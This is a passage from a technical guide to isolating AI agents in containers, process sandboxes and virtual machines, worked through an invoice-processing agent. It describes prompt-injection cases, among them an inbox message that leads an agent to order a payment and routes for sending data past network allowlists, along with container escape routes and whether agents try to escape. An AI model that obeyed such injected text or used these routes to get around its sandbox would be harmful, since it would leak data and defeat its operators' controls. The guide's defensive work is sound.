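OpenAI uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision. For the invoice agent, this is now a false total for a known supplier, within the usual range. The operator could reduce the remaining risk by having a separate program compare the totals with purchase orders.

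These decisions can become outdated when the company connects the agent to something else. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent that a user has authorized only to summarize invoices from an inbox. One message contains an instruction to make a payment, and the agent passes it to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that its own authority was read-only. The payment goes through because the sub-agent has a valid credential. Neither agent's permissions would look unusual in its own table. The operator should attach the read-only limit to the delegated task and have the payment service check it.

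A software update can also add access. OpenAI notes that a read-only connector may later gain the ability to write, and recommends blocking any new function until its owner has reviewed it.

### A disposable sandbox

Suppose a developer wants an agent to check whether an unfamiliar program compiles. The agent works in a new virtual machine with no private files, passwords or logins, and the developer deletes the machine afterwards. The task doesn't need the machine's browser or desktop, but the agent can do little harm with them there. Removing them would take time and might cause a false denial, so the third premise is probably false.

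The Rule of Two allows this arrangement because the agent has no sensitive access. Meta says a prompt injection in such an environment would have no meaningful impact. Willison welcomed the rule but then added a correction to *New prompt injection papers*, pointing out that untrusted input combined with the ability to change state can cause harm even without private data.

His correction is right if the sandbox has an open internet connection. A malicious instruction in the program's documentation could cause the agent to send spam or attack somebody else's server, and deleting the virtual machine wouldn't undo this. The results can also cause harm after they leave the sandbox. If the developer copies the compiled program to a laptop and runs it, any malicious code in it runs with the developer's access.

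The developer should therefore restrict the network to the servers that supply the necessary packages, and treat the compiled program as untrusted. b0yan9 also recommends limiting processor time, memory, disk use and bandwidth, so that a runaway agent can't slow down other users. With those limits in place, the agent can have administrator rights and install any software inside the virtual machine. The harness should stay outside, because an attacker could use its secret key for the model.

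### A shared desktop

Suppose the invoice agent runs in the desktop session of a blind employee who uses a screen reader. The agent doesn't need the accessibility interface, so an operator who followed the table might switch it off. But the screen reader depends on that interface, and without it the employee couldn't use her computer.

The second premise concerns what the agent's task needs, but switching off the interface affects everyone who uses the desktop. The harm to a user who relies on it counts against removal, even though the workload's success criteria don't include it. That harm would be very large compared with the small reduction in risk, especially as the operator can block only the agent's access.

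On macOS, the operator can deny the agent the Accessibility permission. Windows and Linux generally have no equivalent, so the operator has to move the agent out of the employee's session. b0yan9 recommends running each agent under its own system user account and granting it files explicitly. The agent's account shouldn't be able to connect to the employee's display or accessibility bus. A container without those connections would also work for the invoice job, and neither arrangement affects the screen reader.

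If the agent's job is to help the employee operate programs that work badly with her screen reader, it may need the accessibility interface, and it will see private data and text from strangers. The operator can still require approval before the agent sends or changes anything, but the approval dialog has to work with her screen reader.

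## How a container withholds devices, files, network and credentials

Most of the operator's decisions for the invoice agent are about what goes into a container. A program such as Docker builds each container by applying several Linux kernel mechanisms to ordinary processes, and each mechanism controls a different kind of access.

| Mechanism | What it controls | Docker's default |
|---|---|---|
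| Namespaces | Which processes, network interfaces and other system resources the container can see | Separate from the host's, apart from user IDs |
| Mounts | Which files the container can see | Only the files in its image |
| Device rules | Which hardware the container can use | A few harmless devices, such as `/dev/null` |
| Capabilities | Which administrator powers a root process has | 14 of about 40 |
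| System-call filter (seccomp) | Which requests programs can make to the kernel | Blocks about 44 of more than 300 |
| Security module (AppArmor or SELinux) | Which files and operations a program may use, whatever its user's permissions | On, where the host is set up for it |
| User | Which files the container's processes may open or change | Root, unless the image names another user |
| Read-only file system | Whether programs can change the image's files | Off |

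All of these restrictions depend on the kernel that the container shares with the host, so a kernel bug could defeat several of them at once.

### Namespaces and mounts

A namespace gives a group of processes its own version of a resource that the whole machine would otherwise share. The Linux manual page *namespaces(7)* lists eight types. The process namespace hides the host's other programs, so the agent can't list or stop them. The network namespace gives the container its own interfaces, ports and firewall rules. The others cover mount points, user IDs, message queues, the host name, resource groups and some clocks.

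A user namespace can map root in the container to an unprivileged user on the host, but Docker leaves this feature off by default, according to its security documentation. Without it, user 1000 in the container is also user 1000 on the host, which is often the first employee's account. An agent running as user 1000 would then have that employee's rights over any folder the operator mounts, so the agent should run under a user ID that no real user has.

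A container's files come from its image. Host files appear only if the operator mounts them, and a mount can be read-only. The operator doesn't have to remember to exclude payroll files, for example, because they are absent by default. "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" (1975) calls this principle fail-safe defaults.

If the operator misspells the invoice folder's path when mounting it with Docker's `-v` option, Docker creates an empty folder with the misspelled name and starts the container anyway. The agent would find no invoices and might report a total of zero. With the newer `--mount` option, Docker normally stops with an error instead.

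The other mistake is to mount too much and rely on the read-only setting. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* warns that even read-only access to a code directory can expose credentials. It lists files to exclude or clean before mounting the directory, including `.env` files, private keys and the settings folders of cloud services. An accounts department's shared folder could easily contain a password file as well as invoices.

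### Device rules

Linux programs reach most hardware through device files, such as `/dev/video0` for a camera. The kernel's device controller decides which of these a container can use. It controls who can create new device files as well as who can access existing ones, according to documentation posted to LKML (2017), the kernel developers' mailing list. A root process in the container therefore can't reach the camera by creating its own device file.

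In the current version of the controller, a small program runs in the kernel whenever a process tries to use a device. The program receives the kind of access requested (create, read or write) and the device's type and numbers, according to eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_CGROUP_DEVICE*. If the program returns 0, the attempt fails with a permission error.

Docker sets the rules, so operators don't have to write these programs themselves. An operator passes in a device with the `--device` option, which by default lets the container read the device, write to it and create device files for it. Adding `:r` after the device's name limits the container to reading.

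### Capabilities, system calls and security modules

Linux divides root's power into units called capabilities. Datadog's *Kernel capabilities in Linux should only be granted when necessary* lists the 14 that Docker leaves in place. One of them, DAC_OVERRIDE, lets a process ignore file permissions. Docker withholds SYS_ADMIN, so mounting a file system in an ordinary container fails.

The invoice agent needs none of the 14 capabilities, so the operator can drop them all. Red Hat notes that if the container system drops a capability before it starts the container, processes inside can't get it back, even by running a program that normally gains root's powers. Dropping capabilities usually causes little disruption, though Datadog warns that dropping NET_RAW, for example, may affect some networking utilities.

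The system-call filter covers some things that namespaces don't. The kernel keyring, which stores keys for programs, has no namespace, so Docker's default filter blocks the calls that use it. According to Docker's page on the filter, it also blocks `io_uring`, an interface for fast input and output, because attackers could use vulnerabilities in that interface to break out of containers. It blocks one type of socket because of a 2026 vulnerability in the kernel's cryptography interface.

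Docker recommends keeping the default filter, while Anthropic points out that a custom one can block more. A custom filter suits a container that runs one fixed program, but for an agent with a shell and Python it adds little protection and may break something the agent rarely does.

Security modules such as AppArmor and SELinux add rules that apply regardless of a user's ordinary permissions. Docker describes its AppArmor template as an extra safety net that overlaps greatly with capabilities. SELinux can wrongly block a container from reading a mounted folder because the folder has the wrong security label, even though the file permissions look right. Adding `:z` or `:Z` to the `-v` option makes Docker relabel the folder.

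### How the host's screen, sound and accessibility tree get into a container

None of these defaults gives a container the host's desktop. A program in a container can see the host's screen or operate its windows only if someone passes in the socket or device that carries that access. On a typical Linux desktop, these are the usual ways in:

| Host access | What passes it in |
|---|---|
| Screen and input under X11 | The display socket in `/tmp/.X11-unix`, usually with an access key |
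| Windows and input under Wayland | The Wayland socket in `/run/user/1000` |
| Other programs' accessibility trees | The accessibility bus socket, or the session bus through which programs find it |
| Speakers and microphone | The devices in `/dev/snd`, or the sound server's socket |
| Camera | A device such as `/dev/video0`, or the media server's socket |
| What the user types | The devices in `/dev/input` |
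| Simulated typing and clicks | The device `/dev/uinput` |

Several of these sockets are normally in `/run/user/1000`, the folder for the first user's session. An operator who mounts the whole folder to get sound working may also expose the display and the accessibility bus to the container.

A container can also reach a host socket without a mount. Linux abstract sockets have a name but no file, and the network namespace isolates them, according to Linux man-pages' *network_namespaces(7)*. X11 servers have often listened on one. A container started with `--network host` shares the host's network namespace, so its programs may be able to connect to the display without a mounted socket. They still need any access key the display requires.

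Many ready-made images for computer-use agents start their own virtual desktop inside the container, with its own accessibility bus and a display server that draws to memory instead of a monitor. The agent can take screenshots and click buttons there, but it sees only programs that run in the same container. It can't reach the employee's mail unless someone logs in to it from the container's browser.

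The operator therefore can't tell from a working screenshot tool whether the agent can see the host, because that depends on which display server the tool connects to. If it connects to the container's own server, removing the desktop mainly saves space and leaves less software to maintain, but if it connects to the host's, removing the connection is urgent.

Publishing a port so that staff can view an agent's virtual desktop remotely can also expose the desktop to outsiders. Docker publishes the port on all the host's network interfaces unless the operator gives an address such as 127.0.0.1. According to Docker's reference for the `docker run` command, outsiders can reach the port even if the operator has blocked it with UFW, a common Linux firewall tool. Anyone who connects to an unprotected viewer could operate the agent's desktop.

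### Grants that undo the isolation

A few options cancel most of the protections above, and `--privileged` is the broadest. It enables every capability, turns off the default system-call filter and security module profiles, and grants access to all host devices. Red Hat shows that in Podman, a similar program, it also exposes parts of `/proc` that containers normally can't see. Docker warns that a privileged container can get a root shell on the host. People often use the option to fix a single permission error when granting one capability or one device would usually have been enough.

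Mounting Docker's control socket, `/var/run/docker.sock`, is as dangerous but looks safer. Like membership of the `docker` group, it lets the agent start a second container that can access the host's disk and isn't bound by the first container's restrictions.

Mounting Docker's control socket read-only protects the socket file from changes, but programs can still send requests through it. Anthropic's recommended setup relies on this behavior to route all of the agent's traffic through a proxy's socket that is mounted read-only. Docker's `--use-api-socket` option mounts the control socket along with the credentials for using it.

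Broad host mounts can have the same result more slowly. An agent with write access to an employee's home folder can change a startup script, which then runs on the host with the employee's permissions the next time the employee opens a terminal. Each namespace shared with the host removes one protection. For example, `--pid=host` lets the container see every process on the machine.

### What a GPU adds

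An operator might give a container access to a graphics processor (GPU) to speed up text recognition or run a model locally. Programs in the container can then call the GPU's driver directly. The driver runs in the host's kernel, so a bug in it could let a program escape the container.

The option can also give the container more than the device. Docker supports the Container Device Interface, a standard in which a file describes how to attach a piece of hardware. The file can add environment variables, mounts of host files such as driver libraries, and hooks, which are programs that run during container setup. An operator who approves "one GPU" approves all of these additions, so somebody should read the file.

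Docker can give a container a single GPU, selected by its identifier, which is better than passing in all of them. The invoice agent doesn't need a GPU, because an ordinary processor handles text recognition well enough for a few scans a month.

### Restricting outbound traffic

By default, Docker connects a new container to a network from which it can usually reach the internet. The simplest restriction is `--network none`, which blocks DNS lookups and direct connections to other machines.

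An agent that needs a few servers can reach them through a proxy, a program that forwards its requests. In Anthropic's design, the container still has no network. The proxy runs on the host, and the operator mounts the proxy's socket into the container. The proxy forwards requests only to servers on an allowlist and can log every request.

Setting the environment variable `HTTP_PROXY` in a container with normal network access doesn't enforce the allowlist, because some programs don't use the variable. Anthropic gives the example of `fetch()` in Node.js, which connects directly by default and so bypasses the proxy. With `--network none`, that connection fails, which is safe but may block a permitted request until somebody changes the program's settings.

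OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the allowlist rules in Codex, its coding agent. A plain name such as `example.com` matches only that host, and `*.example.com` matches its subdomains but not `example.com` itself. A rule that denies a host always overrides one that allows it. By default, Codex also blocks names that lead to private addresses, even if they are on the allowlist, so that the agent can't use a permitted name to reach the company's own network.

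Allowlists have several weaknesses:

- An attacker who controls a name can change its address after the proxy has checked it. OpenAI says its check reduces this risk but can't eliminate it.
- A lookup can carry data by itself. If the agent looks up a name that begins with stolen text, the text reaches whoever runs the name server for that domain. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* therefore recommends limiting lookups to trusted servers.
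- A proxy that can't read encrypted traffic has to believe the host name it receives. A program can name a permitted site and then ask the servers behind it for a different one, a trick known as domain fronting.
- The agent can send data to any site on the list. If the list includes a public code-hosting site, malicious instructions could make the agent post the invoices there.

The last weakness matters most in practice because exploiting it takes no technical trick. The best allowlist for the invoice agent is empty, which is possible because the submission tool runs outside the container.

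### The two-phase pattern

Coding agents often need the internet to install packages, but may not need it afterwards. Codex cloud, which runs on OpenAI's servers, therefore starts a job with a setup script that can use the network and any secrets the user has configured. It then removes the secrets and starts the agent, which has no internet access by default.

Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* shows the same pattern in a few lines of code. The program that controls the sandbox allows access to two sites, runs a package installation and then blocks all web requests without restarting the sandbox. The change is one-way, as Meta's Rule of Two requires, because the agent can't reopen the network by asking.

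The pattern protects the second phase much better than the first, setup, when secrets and internet access are available together. Installing a package often runs code from that package, so a malicious one could send the secrets away before the agent starts. A setup script might also save a password in a settings file, where the agent could read it later. Operators should use as few secrets as possible during setup and check what files it leaves.

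Legitimate tasks that turn out to need another package are the most likely to fail. A developer's agent may stop halfway, or write a poor replacement for a library it couldn't download. If the job repeats, the operator can add the package to the setup script and run the job again. The invoice operator can treat building the image as the first phase, which needs no secrets.

### Keeping credentials outside

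An agent can misuse or leak any credential it can read. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) compares three ways to let an agent use a protected service.

The simplest way to give a container credentials is to put an access token in an environment variable or file. Every program in the container can then read the token, and anyone who steals it can use it from anywhere until it expires or someone revokes it. A safer option is to give the container a token that only proves the container's identity, which it can exchange for a very short-lived access token, but many services don't support this exchange.

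The third option is a proxy that adds the credential outside the sandbox:

1. A program in the sandbox sends a request without a password.
2. The proxy checks whether this sandbox may make the request.
3. If so, the proxy adds the credential and forwards the request to the service.
4. The proxy returns the reply, which should not contain the credential.

To add anything to an encrypted request, a proxy has to decrypt it, change it and encrypt it again. Programs in the sandbox will accept this only if they trust the proxy's certificates. Cloudflare creates a separate certificate authority for each sandbox and keeps the authority's private key outside the sandbox. A program that uses its own list of trusted certificates may still fail to connect.

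Credential injection stops the agent from stealing the credential, but not from using it. Cloudflare's simplest example attaches a token to every request that the sandbox sends to GitHub. An agent that follows malicious instructions could do anything on GitHub that the token permits, which makes the proxy another confused deputy. The operator has to limit the token's permissions or have the proxy check each operation.

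In another Cloudflare example, the proxy allows only GET requests, which normally read data. This prevents most changes, but a GET request can still carry stolen text in its URL.

Anthropic also describes custom tools that run outside the sandbox and make the authenticated requests themselves. The invoice agent's submission tool works this way. It doesn't have to intercept encrypted traffic, and it gives the agent one operation instead of access to a whole website.

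### Where the harness runs

A harness that runs in the container needs a route to the model's servers, and the programs the agent starts can use that route too.

Anthropic's guide assumes this arrangement for its own agent, Claude Code. It limits the route with a proxy that also holds the key for the model. The proxy should replace any key that comes from inside the container. Otherwise, malicious instructions could give the agent an attacker's key, and the agent could use it to send the invoices to the attacker's account with the model provider.

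The arrangement is worse if the container also holds the key. Codex normally runs commands in its own sandbox, but Docker's restrictions can prevent that sandbox from starting. In that case, OpenAI advises operators to turn off Codex's sandbox and rely on the container for isolation. It warns that a malicious project can then steal anything in the container, including Codex's credentials, and says to use this setup only with trusted projects.

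If the harness runs outside the container, it can pass commands in and collect the output, so the container needs no network. This suits the invoice agent best, but it requires more trust in the harness. A harness that sends commands through Docker needs permission to control Docker, which on an ordinary installation amounts to root access to the host. The operator should run the harness on a machine with nothing else of value, or run Docker in rootless mode, which doesn't require root.

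The harness must also never run anything the agent can edit. NVIDIA warns about hooks, which are commands a harness runs automatically at certain moments, and about the commands that start local tool servers. Both often run outside the sandbox. If the harness reads its hooks from a settings file in the agent's working folder, the agent can add a command to that file, which the harness then runs on the host.

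### NVIDIA's controls

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests AI systems by attacking them, lists three controls as mandatory and six as recommended. The list is mainly for coding agents and is based on the team's experience, without published measurements. It is still a useful check on the invoice agent's design.

| Control | Status | In the invoice agent's design |
|---|---|---|
| Block network access except to known-good places | Mandatory | The container has no network |
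| Block file writes outside the workspace | Mandatory | The agent can write only to an output folder and temporary storage |
| Block writes to agent configuration files, wherever they are | Mandatory | The harness keeps its settings outside the container |
| Prevent reads outside the workspace | Recommended | The container holds one month's invoices and no other host data |
| Sandbox the whole development environment, including hooks and startup scripts | Recommended | Partly met: the harness is outside, but runs nothing the agent wrote |
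| Separate the sandbox's kernel from the host's | Recommended | Not met by an ordinary container |
| Require fresh approval for every exception to the isolation | Recommended | The design has no exceptions |
| Inject secrets instead of sharing them | Recommended | The submission tool holds the credential |
| Clear out sandboxes so that code and secrets don't accumulate | Recommended | Each run gets a new container |

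NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce these limits because a harness can't monitor a program after starting it, and so can't stop a permitted script from making a forbidden request.

Blocking reads outside the workspace is only recommended, perhaps because stolen data is of little use to an attacker while the network is closed. But withholding other files takes no extra work in a container, so there is rarely a reason to skip it.

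### A launch configuration for the invoice agent

The operator first builds an image with the programs the job needs:

```dockerfile
FROM debian:stable-slim
RUN apt-get update \
 && apt-get install -y --no-install-recommends \
      python3 poppler-utils tesseract-ocr \
 && rm -rf /var/lib/apt/lists/*
```

The last two packages extract text from PDFs and recognize text in scans. The image has no desktop, browser, input tools or accessibility bus. It still includes Debian's package installer, `apt`, but `apt` can't install anything under the settings below. The operator could also delete it at the end of the build.

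The harness runs on the host. For the October run, it starts the container with this command, which adapts Anthropic's hardened example:

```bash
docker run --detach --rm --init \
  --name invoices-2026-10 \
  --network none \
  --user 7000:7000 \
  --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges=true \
  --read-only \
  --tmpfs /tmp:rw,noexec,nosuid,size=256m \
  --env HOME=/tmp \
  --ipc private \
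  --memory 2g --cpus 2 --pids-limit 100 \
  --mount type=bind,src=/srv/invoices/2026-10,dst=/in,readonly \
  --mount type=bind,src=/srv/totals/2026-10,dst=/out \
  --workdir /out \
  invoice-agent:2026-10 sleep 3600
```

The container does nothing by itself except wait for an hour. When the model asks to run a command, the harness runs it there with `docker exec`. The restrictive settings have these effects:

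| Setting | Access it removes | Legitimate work it can break |
|---|---|---|
| `--network none` | All direct connections to other machines, and the host's abstract sockets | Package installation; programs that download fonts or language data |
| `--user 7000:7000` | Root's rights, and any employee's rights over mounted files | Package installation; saving the table, if user 7000 can't write to the output folder |
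| `--cap-drop ALL` | The 14 default capabilities | Some network tools; programs that start as root and then switch user |
| `no-new-privileges` | Gaining rights through `sudo`, `su` and similar programs | Scripts that call `sudo` |
| `--read-only` | Changes to the image's programs and settings | Package installation; programs that save logs or caches in system folders |
| `noexec` on `/tmp` | Running a program file directly from the temporary folder | Tools that unpack a program there and start it |
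| `size=256m` on `/tmp` | Unlimited temporary storage | Large scans that need more space |
| `--ipc private` | Shared memory and message queues of the host and other containers | Programs that exchange data with the host this way |
| Memory, processor and process limits | The ability to slow down or crash the host | Text recognition on very large scans |
| Read-only `/in` | Changes to invoices, and sight of other months | Programs that save a temporary file beside the original; late invoices in another folder |
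| One folder at `/out` | Changes to earlier tables and other host files | Comparisons with last month's table |
| `--rm` and `sleep 3600` | Use of the container after an hour | Slow runs; looking through the container after a failure |

The default system-call filter, device rules and security profile also apply, because nothing in the command turns them off. The command doesn't pass in a device, a GPU, a display socket or Docker's control socket. It sets only one environment variable, `HOME`, which gives programs somewhere to save settings on a read-only system.

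Some of these settings protect much less than others. The `noexec` setting doesn't stop the agent from running a Python script in `/tmp`, because Python only has to read the file. The agent can probably also run programs from `/out`. The setting hardly interferes with this job. If it does break a useful tool, an operator can remove it without much worry, whereas removing `--network none` would be far more serious.

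The agent can create a symbolic link, a file that points to another path, in the output folder `/out`. If it names the link `totals.csv` and points it at a payroll file on the host, a submission tool there might follow the link and read the payroll file with its own permissions. The tool should reject links, or the harness should read the table by running a command inside the container, where the payroll file doesn't exist. The `/out` mount also has no size limit, so the operator may want to put the folder on a small disk partition.

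If a supplier's invoices could be read only in a browser, the operator would have to loosen several settings. Browsers use shared memory heavily, and Docker's default 64 MB can make pages crash, so the command would need a larger `--shm-size`. The `--ipc none` setting would probably stop the browser from working because it removes the shared-memory folder. The browser also needs a writable folder for its profile.

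Chrome's sandbox isolates web pages by creating new namespaces, which Docker's default filter blocks. Many people respond by turning off the sandbox or running the container with `--privileged`. Without the sandbox, a malicious page that exploits a browser bug can reach everything in the container. Privileged mode could let such a page take over the host. It is usually better to use a custom filter that matches Docker's default but also allows the browser to create namespaces.

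## Choosing between a process sandbox, a container and a virtual machine

Careful settings can't protect the invoice agent's container against a bug in the host's kernel. A virtual machine would isolate the agent more strongly, but it would be somewhat slower and less convenient. For an agent that works on a developer's own files, a process sandbox, which is lighter than a container, may be more practical.

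### Five types of isolation

A process sandbox runs a program directly on the host, and the host's kernel blocks some of the program's requests. The program uses the tools and files already on the machine, so it doesn't need an image to supply them, as a container does.

gVisor puts a second kernel between a container and the host. This second kernel runs as an ordinary program, answers most system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the host's kernel. An attacker normally has to break out of gVisor before attacking the host.

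A virtual machine runs its own complete kernel on virtual hardware supplied by a program called a hypervisor. A microVM is a virtual machine with very little virtual hardware, so it starts faster and leaves less to attack. Firecracker is a widely used example. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a system that gives every agent job its own Firecracker microVM, and adds that Kata Containers does something similar for ordinary containers.

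| Type | What it shares with the host | Compatibility | GPU support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The kernel, and any files and programs the rules allow | Runs the host's own tools, if the rules cover the files they use | The host's driver, if the rules allow the device |
| Container | The kernel | Almost any Linux program | The host's driver |
| Container with gVisor | A small part of the kernel's interface | Most Linux programs, but some system calls are missing | Some NVIDIA GPUs, through the host's driver |
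| MicroVM | The hardware and the hypervisor | Almost any Linux program, if the host supports hardware virtualization | Often none |
| Full virtual machine | The hardware and the hypervisor | Other operating systems too, including a Windows desktop | Can take over a whole GPU and run its own driver |

Giving a workload GPU access can weaken its isolation. gVisor, like an ordinary container, still exposes the host's GPU driver to the workload. A full virtual machine avoids this by running its own driver, but the host usually can't use that GPU at the same time. An operator who needs a GPU inside a microVM should check GPU support first, because it may determine which option is usable.

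### How Sandlock confines a single command

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a process sandbox for Linux, made for agents that run many short commands on a developer's machine. The sandbox needs no administrator rights. Wang works for Multikernel, the company that develops it.

Sandlock enforces fixed rules in the kernel and sends other decisions to a supervisor, a small program that runs outside the sandbox:

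1. Sandlock creates a process for the command and holds it before any of the command's code runs.
2. Landlock, a Linux feature that lets an ordinary program restrict itself, limits which files the process can read or write and which network ports it can use.
3. A seccomp filter blocks some system calls outright and sends others to the supervisor.
4. The command starts. When it makes one of the calls that the supervisor handles, the kernel pauses it until the supervisor answers.

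The supervisor has to prevent a program from changing a request after the supervisor has checked it. A program could ask to connect to a permitted address, then have a second thread swap in another address. Sandlock's supervisor therefore copies the address, checks the copy and opens the connection itself. It also looks up permitted host names only once, at the start, so an attacker can't redirect a name afterwards.

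An operator can give each stage of a job different access. In an invoice job, for example, the first stage could read the folder without network access, then pass a table to a second stage that can reach the internal service but not the folder. Wang and Zheng present this as a way to break Willison's lethal trifecta, but acknowledge that a compromised first stage can still put false data in the table.

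Sandlock can also hold back a command's file changes until the harness accepts or discards them. The harness could then check a table before it reaches the output folder.

Some of the supervisor's checks are weak by design. It can detect when the agent starts the download tool `curl`, but Wang and Zheng warn that an attacker can rename the tool. They recommend treating the name as a cue to tighten the kernel's rules. The memory limits also rely on intercepted calls, so Linux's ordinary resource groups protect better against a program that deliberately exhausts the machine's memory.

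Another weakness of a process sandbox on a desktop is that it runs in the employee's session, which also contains the display socket and the accessibility bus. Rules about reading and writing files don't necessarily stop a program from connecting to a socket, so the operator has to make sure some other rule covers both connections.

### Start-up time and running cost

Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock on a workstation with a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 5500U processor, 8 GB of memory and Linux 6.18. They ran the same programs in Sandlock, in ordinary Docker, which runs as root, and without isolation. They measured start-up time as the median of 20 runs of a command that prints a line of text. They measured runtime overhead with Redis, a database, as the median of five runs of 100,000 requests each.

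| Test | No isolation | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to run a trivial command | About 1 ms | About 6 ms | About 260 ms |
| Redis writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 76% of the speed without isolation |
| Redis reads per second | 73,900 | 74,200 | About 76% of the speed without isolation |
| Small network message and reply, when Sandlock checks each message | 20 µs | 55 µs | 19 µs |

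The start-up difference matters if the harness creates a new sandbox for every command. An agent that runs 30 commands a minute would spend almost eight seconds per minute waiting for Docker, and about a fifth of a second waiting for Sandlock. The harness can instead start one container and run every command in it, as the invoice agent's harness does, but the commands then share the same access and the operator can't restrict each one separately.

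Docker was faster in the last test because it doesn't send each message through a supervisor. Sandlock's extra 35 microseconds would matter to a busy database but not to an agent, which waits far longer for each reply from its model. Docker's Redis result can also change with its network settings, so the 76% figure may not apply to every container setup.

Wang and Zheng didn't run these tests on the other types. They list start-up times of about 100 ms for Firecracker and 200 ms for gVisor without describing a test. *Tracekit Box* cites earlier work that puts Firecracker's start-up in the low hundreds of milliseconds. For full virtual machines, *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) gives "often tens of seconds", also without a measurement. These figures are good enough to distinguish a microVM from a full virtual machine, but not to rank a microVM against a container.

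gVisor's cost depends on what the agent does. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for AI agents in healthcare, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 ms to each new network connection and made sequential file reads about 20 to 40% slower. The model took 500 to 3,000 ms to respond, so users would hardly notice the connection delay. A job that reads thousands of files between model calls would suffer more.

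Each virtual machine also needs memory for its own kernel. This matters little to someone who runs one microVM a month, but a company that runs hundreds of agents on one server has to plan for the extra memory.

### Compatibility

Stronger isolation can also stop useful tools from working. Wang and Zheng ran Python, Node.js and two common build and test tools unmodified in Sandlock after granting access to each tool's temporary folders, but they haven't yet tested a wide range of agent tools. Sandlock also won't start on Linux kernels older than 6.12, which could rule it out on a company's existing servers.

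gVisor can run complete agent systems. Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, set up OpenClaw and two other agents in separate gVisor sandboxes, along with the models and a chat server. Their post appears on gVisor's own site, and one working setup says little about unusual software.

Two products of the same type can differ a great deal. *SideKernel* (2026) tested five microVM sandboxes for coding agents on macOS, including the researchers' own, also called SideKernel. That sandbox and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19 of 23 capability tests, while the other three passed 12. The researchers warn that the result applies only to the barriers they tested, and the products have different purposes. These differences make it worth trying the actual workload in a specific product before rejecting microVMs as a type.

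### Why OpenAI built its own sandbox for Windows

A workload can rule out isolation that seems better in theory, as with OpenAI's coding agent Codex. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, OpenAI engineer Wiesen says that Codex had no sandbox on Windows when he joined its team in September 2025. Users had to either approve nearly every command or let the agent do anything they could do themselves.

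Codex works on the developer's real project with the developer's own tools. macOS and Linux already had suitable process sandboxes, so Wiesen looked for an equivalent on Windows. He considered three candidates and rejected them all:

- AppContainer enforces a strong boundary around an app that knows in advance what it needs. Codex might start a shell, a package manager or any other program on the machine, so nobody could write that list.
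- Windows Sandbox is a disposable virtual machine with a fresh desktop. Codex would have needed a way to move projects and tools in and out, and Windows Home doesn't include the feature.
- Integrity levels prevent a less trusted program from writing to more trusted files. OpenAI could have run Codex at the low level and marked the project folder as low too, but then every other low-integrity program on the machine could also have changed the project.

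The first prototype used a Windows security identifier (SID), the identity that Windows permissions refer to. OpenAI created a SID that belonged to no real user and gave it write access to the project folder. It ran each command with a restricted token, which made Windows check every write twice. A write succeeded only if the developer had permission and so did at least one identity on a short list that included the new SID.

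The prototype explicitly denied writes to some folders inside the project, such as `.git` and `.codex`, which can hold settings and scripts that other programs later use outside the sandbox. The short list also included the Windows group Everyone, so writes to any folder that group can write to would still pass the second check.

Blocking network access was harder because OpenAI did not want to ask for administrator rights, which Windows Firewall generally requires. The prototype instead set environment variables that sent web traffic to a dead address, and placed fake copies of remote-login tools where programs would find them first.

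This caught many ordinary tools, but Wiesen calls it "only advisory". A program could ignore the variables and open its own connection, as it could with `HTTP_PROXY` in a container that has normal network access.

Even an administrator could not have written a firewall rule that applied only to the prototype's commands, because the firewall can match a user or a program but not the extra SID in a restricted token. A rule against the user would have blocked the developer's own network access, and a rule against `python.exe` would have blocked it for every Python program on the machine.

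OpenAI therefore created two Windows users and now runs the agent's commands under one of them. The firewall blocks all outbound traffic from `CodexSandboxOffline` and doesn't restrict `CodexSandboxOnline`. The restricted token still limits writes. Setup requires administrator approval, which may be a nuisance on a company laptop, but the commands run without administrator rights.

Running as one of the new users also stopped Codex from reading much of what the developer could, because Windows doesn't normally let one user read another's profile folder. The setup program fixes this by granting the new users read access to the developer's profile and several system folders.

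For a narrower job, an operator could leave out that last step. If the invoice agent had to run on Windows, running it as a separate user with access to only the invoice and output folders would be much closer to least privilege. The operator would still have to restrict desktop access separately, because Wiesen's design limits only file writes and network access, and the operator shouldn't rely on it to keep commands away from the employee's screen or other windows.

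### Codex's defaults

By default, Codex can read files almost anywhere, write only in the project folder and a few other permitted places, and use no network. Wiesen explains that unlimited write access would make Codex unsafe, while very tight limits would force it to keep asking for approval. Network access is off, Wiesen adds, because malicious code could use it to send data from the machine to the internet.

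He only implies his reason for allowing broad read access. He calls approving nearly every command, "even reads", inefficient and annoying, and Codex has to work with whatever tools and files a developer uses. According to OpenAI's documentation, the sandbox reduces approval fatigue and lets users trust enforced limits instead of the agent's intentions.

Broad read access is reasonable for a general coding assistant, but with it the agent could send files from almost any folder to any site the developer allows. The network block also doesn't cover the model, which runs in the cloud and receives whatever the harness passes to it.

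OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a network policy for the company's internal use of Codex that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Developers can also choose narrower access for a particular task. For example, the read-only profile described in OpenAI's *Permissions* lets Codex inspect a project without editing it.

### Do agents try to escape?

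How strong the boundary has to be depends partly on whether anything inside will attack it. In April 2026, Multikernel argued that agents are not adversaries looking for ways to escape. If that is right, a sandbox mainly has to stop careless or misdirected commands, such as one that deletes a home folder or reads a private key. A process sandbox can do that, with less waiting for the agent and less maintenance for the developer than a container or virtual machine.

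Wang and Zheng assume that a program sandboxed by Sandlock may run code influenced by an attacker, but they exclude kernel bugs from the attacks Sandlock is meant to stop. They also concede that a microVM "remains the right answer" for adversarial workloads from several customers on one machine.

Prompt injection weakens Multikernel's argument even if agents never attack anything unprompted. An agent that follows malicious instructions in an invoice may run whatever code the attacker wrote. The operator therefore has to consider the goals of everyone whose text the agent reads, as well as the agent's own behavior.

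### The Hugging Face incident

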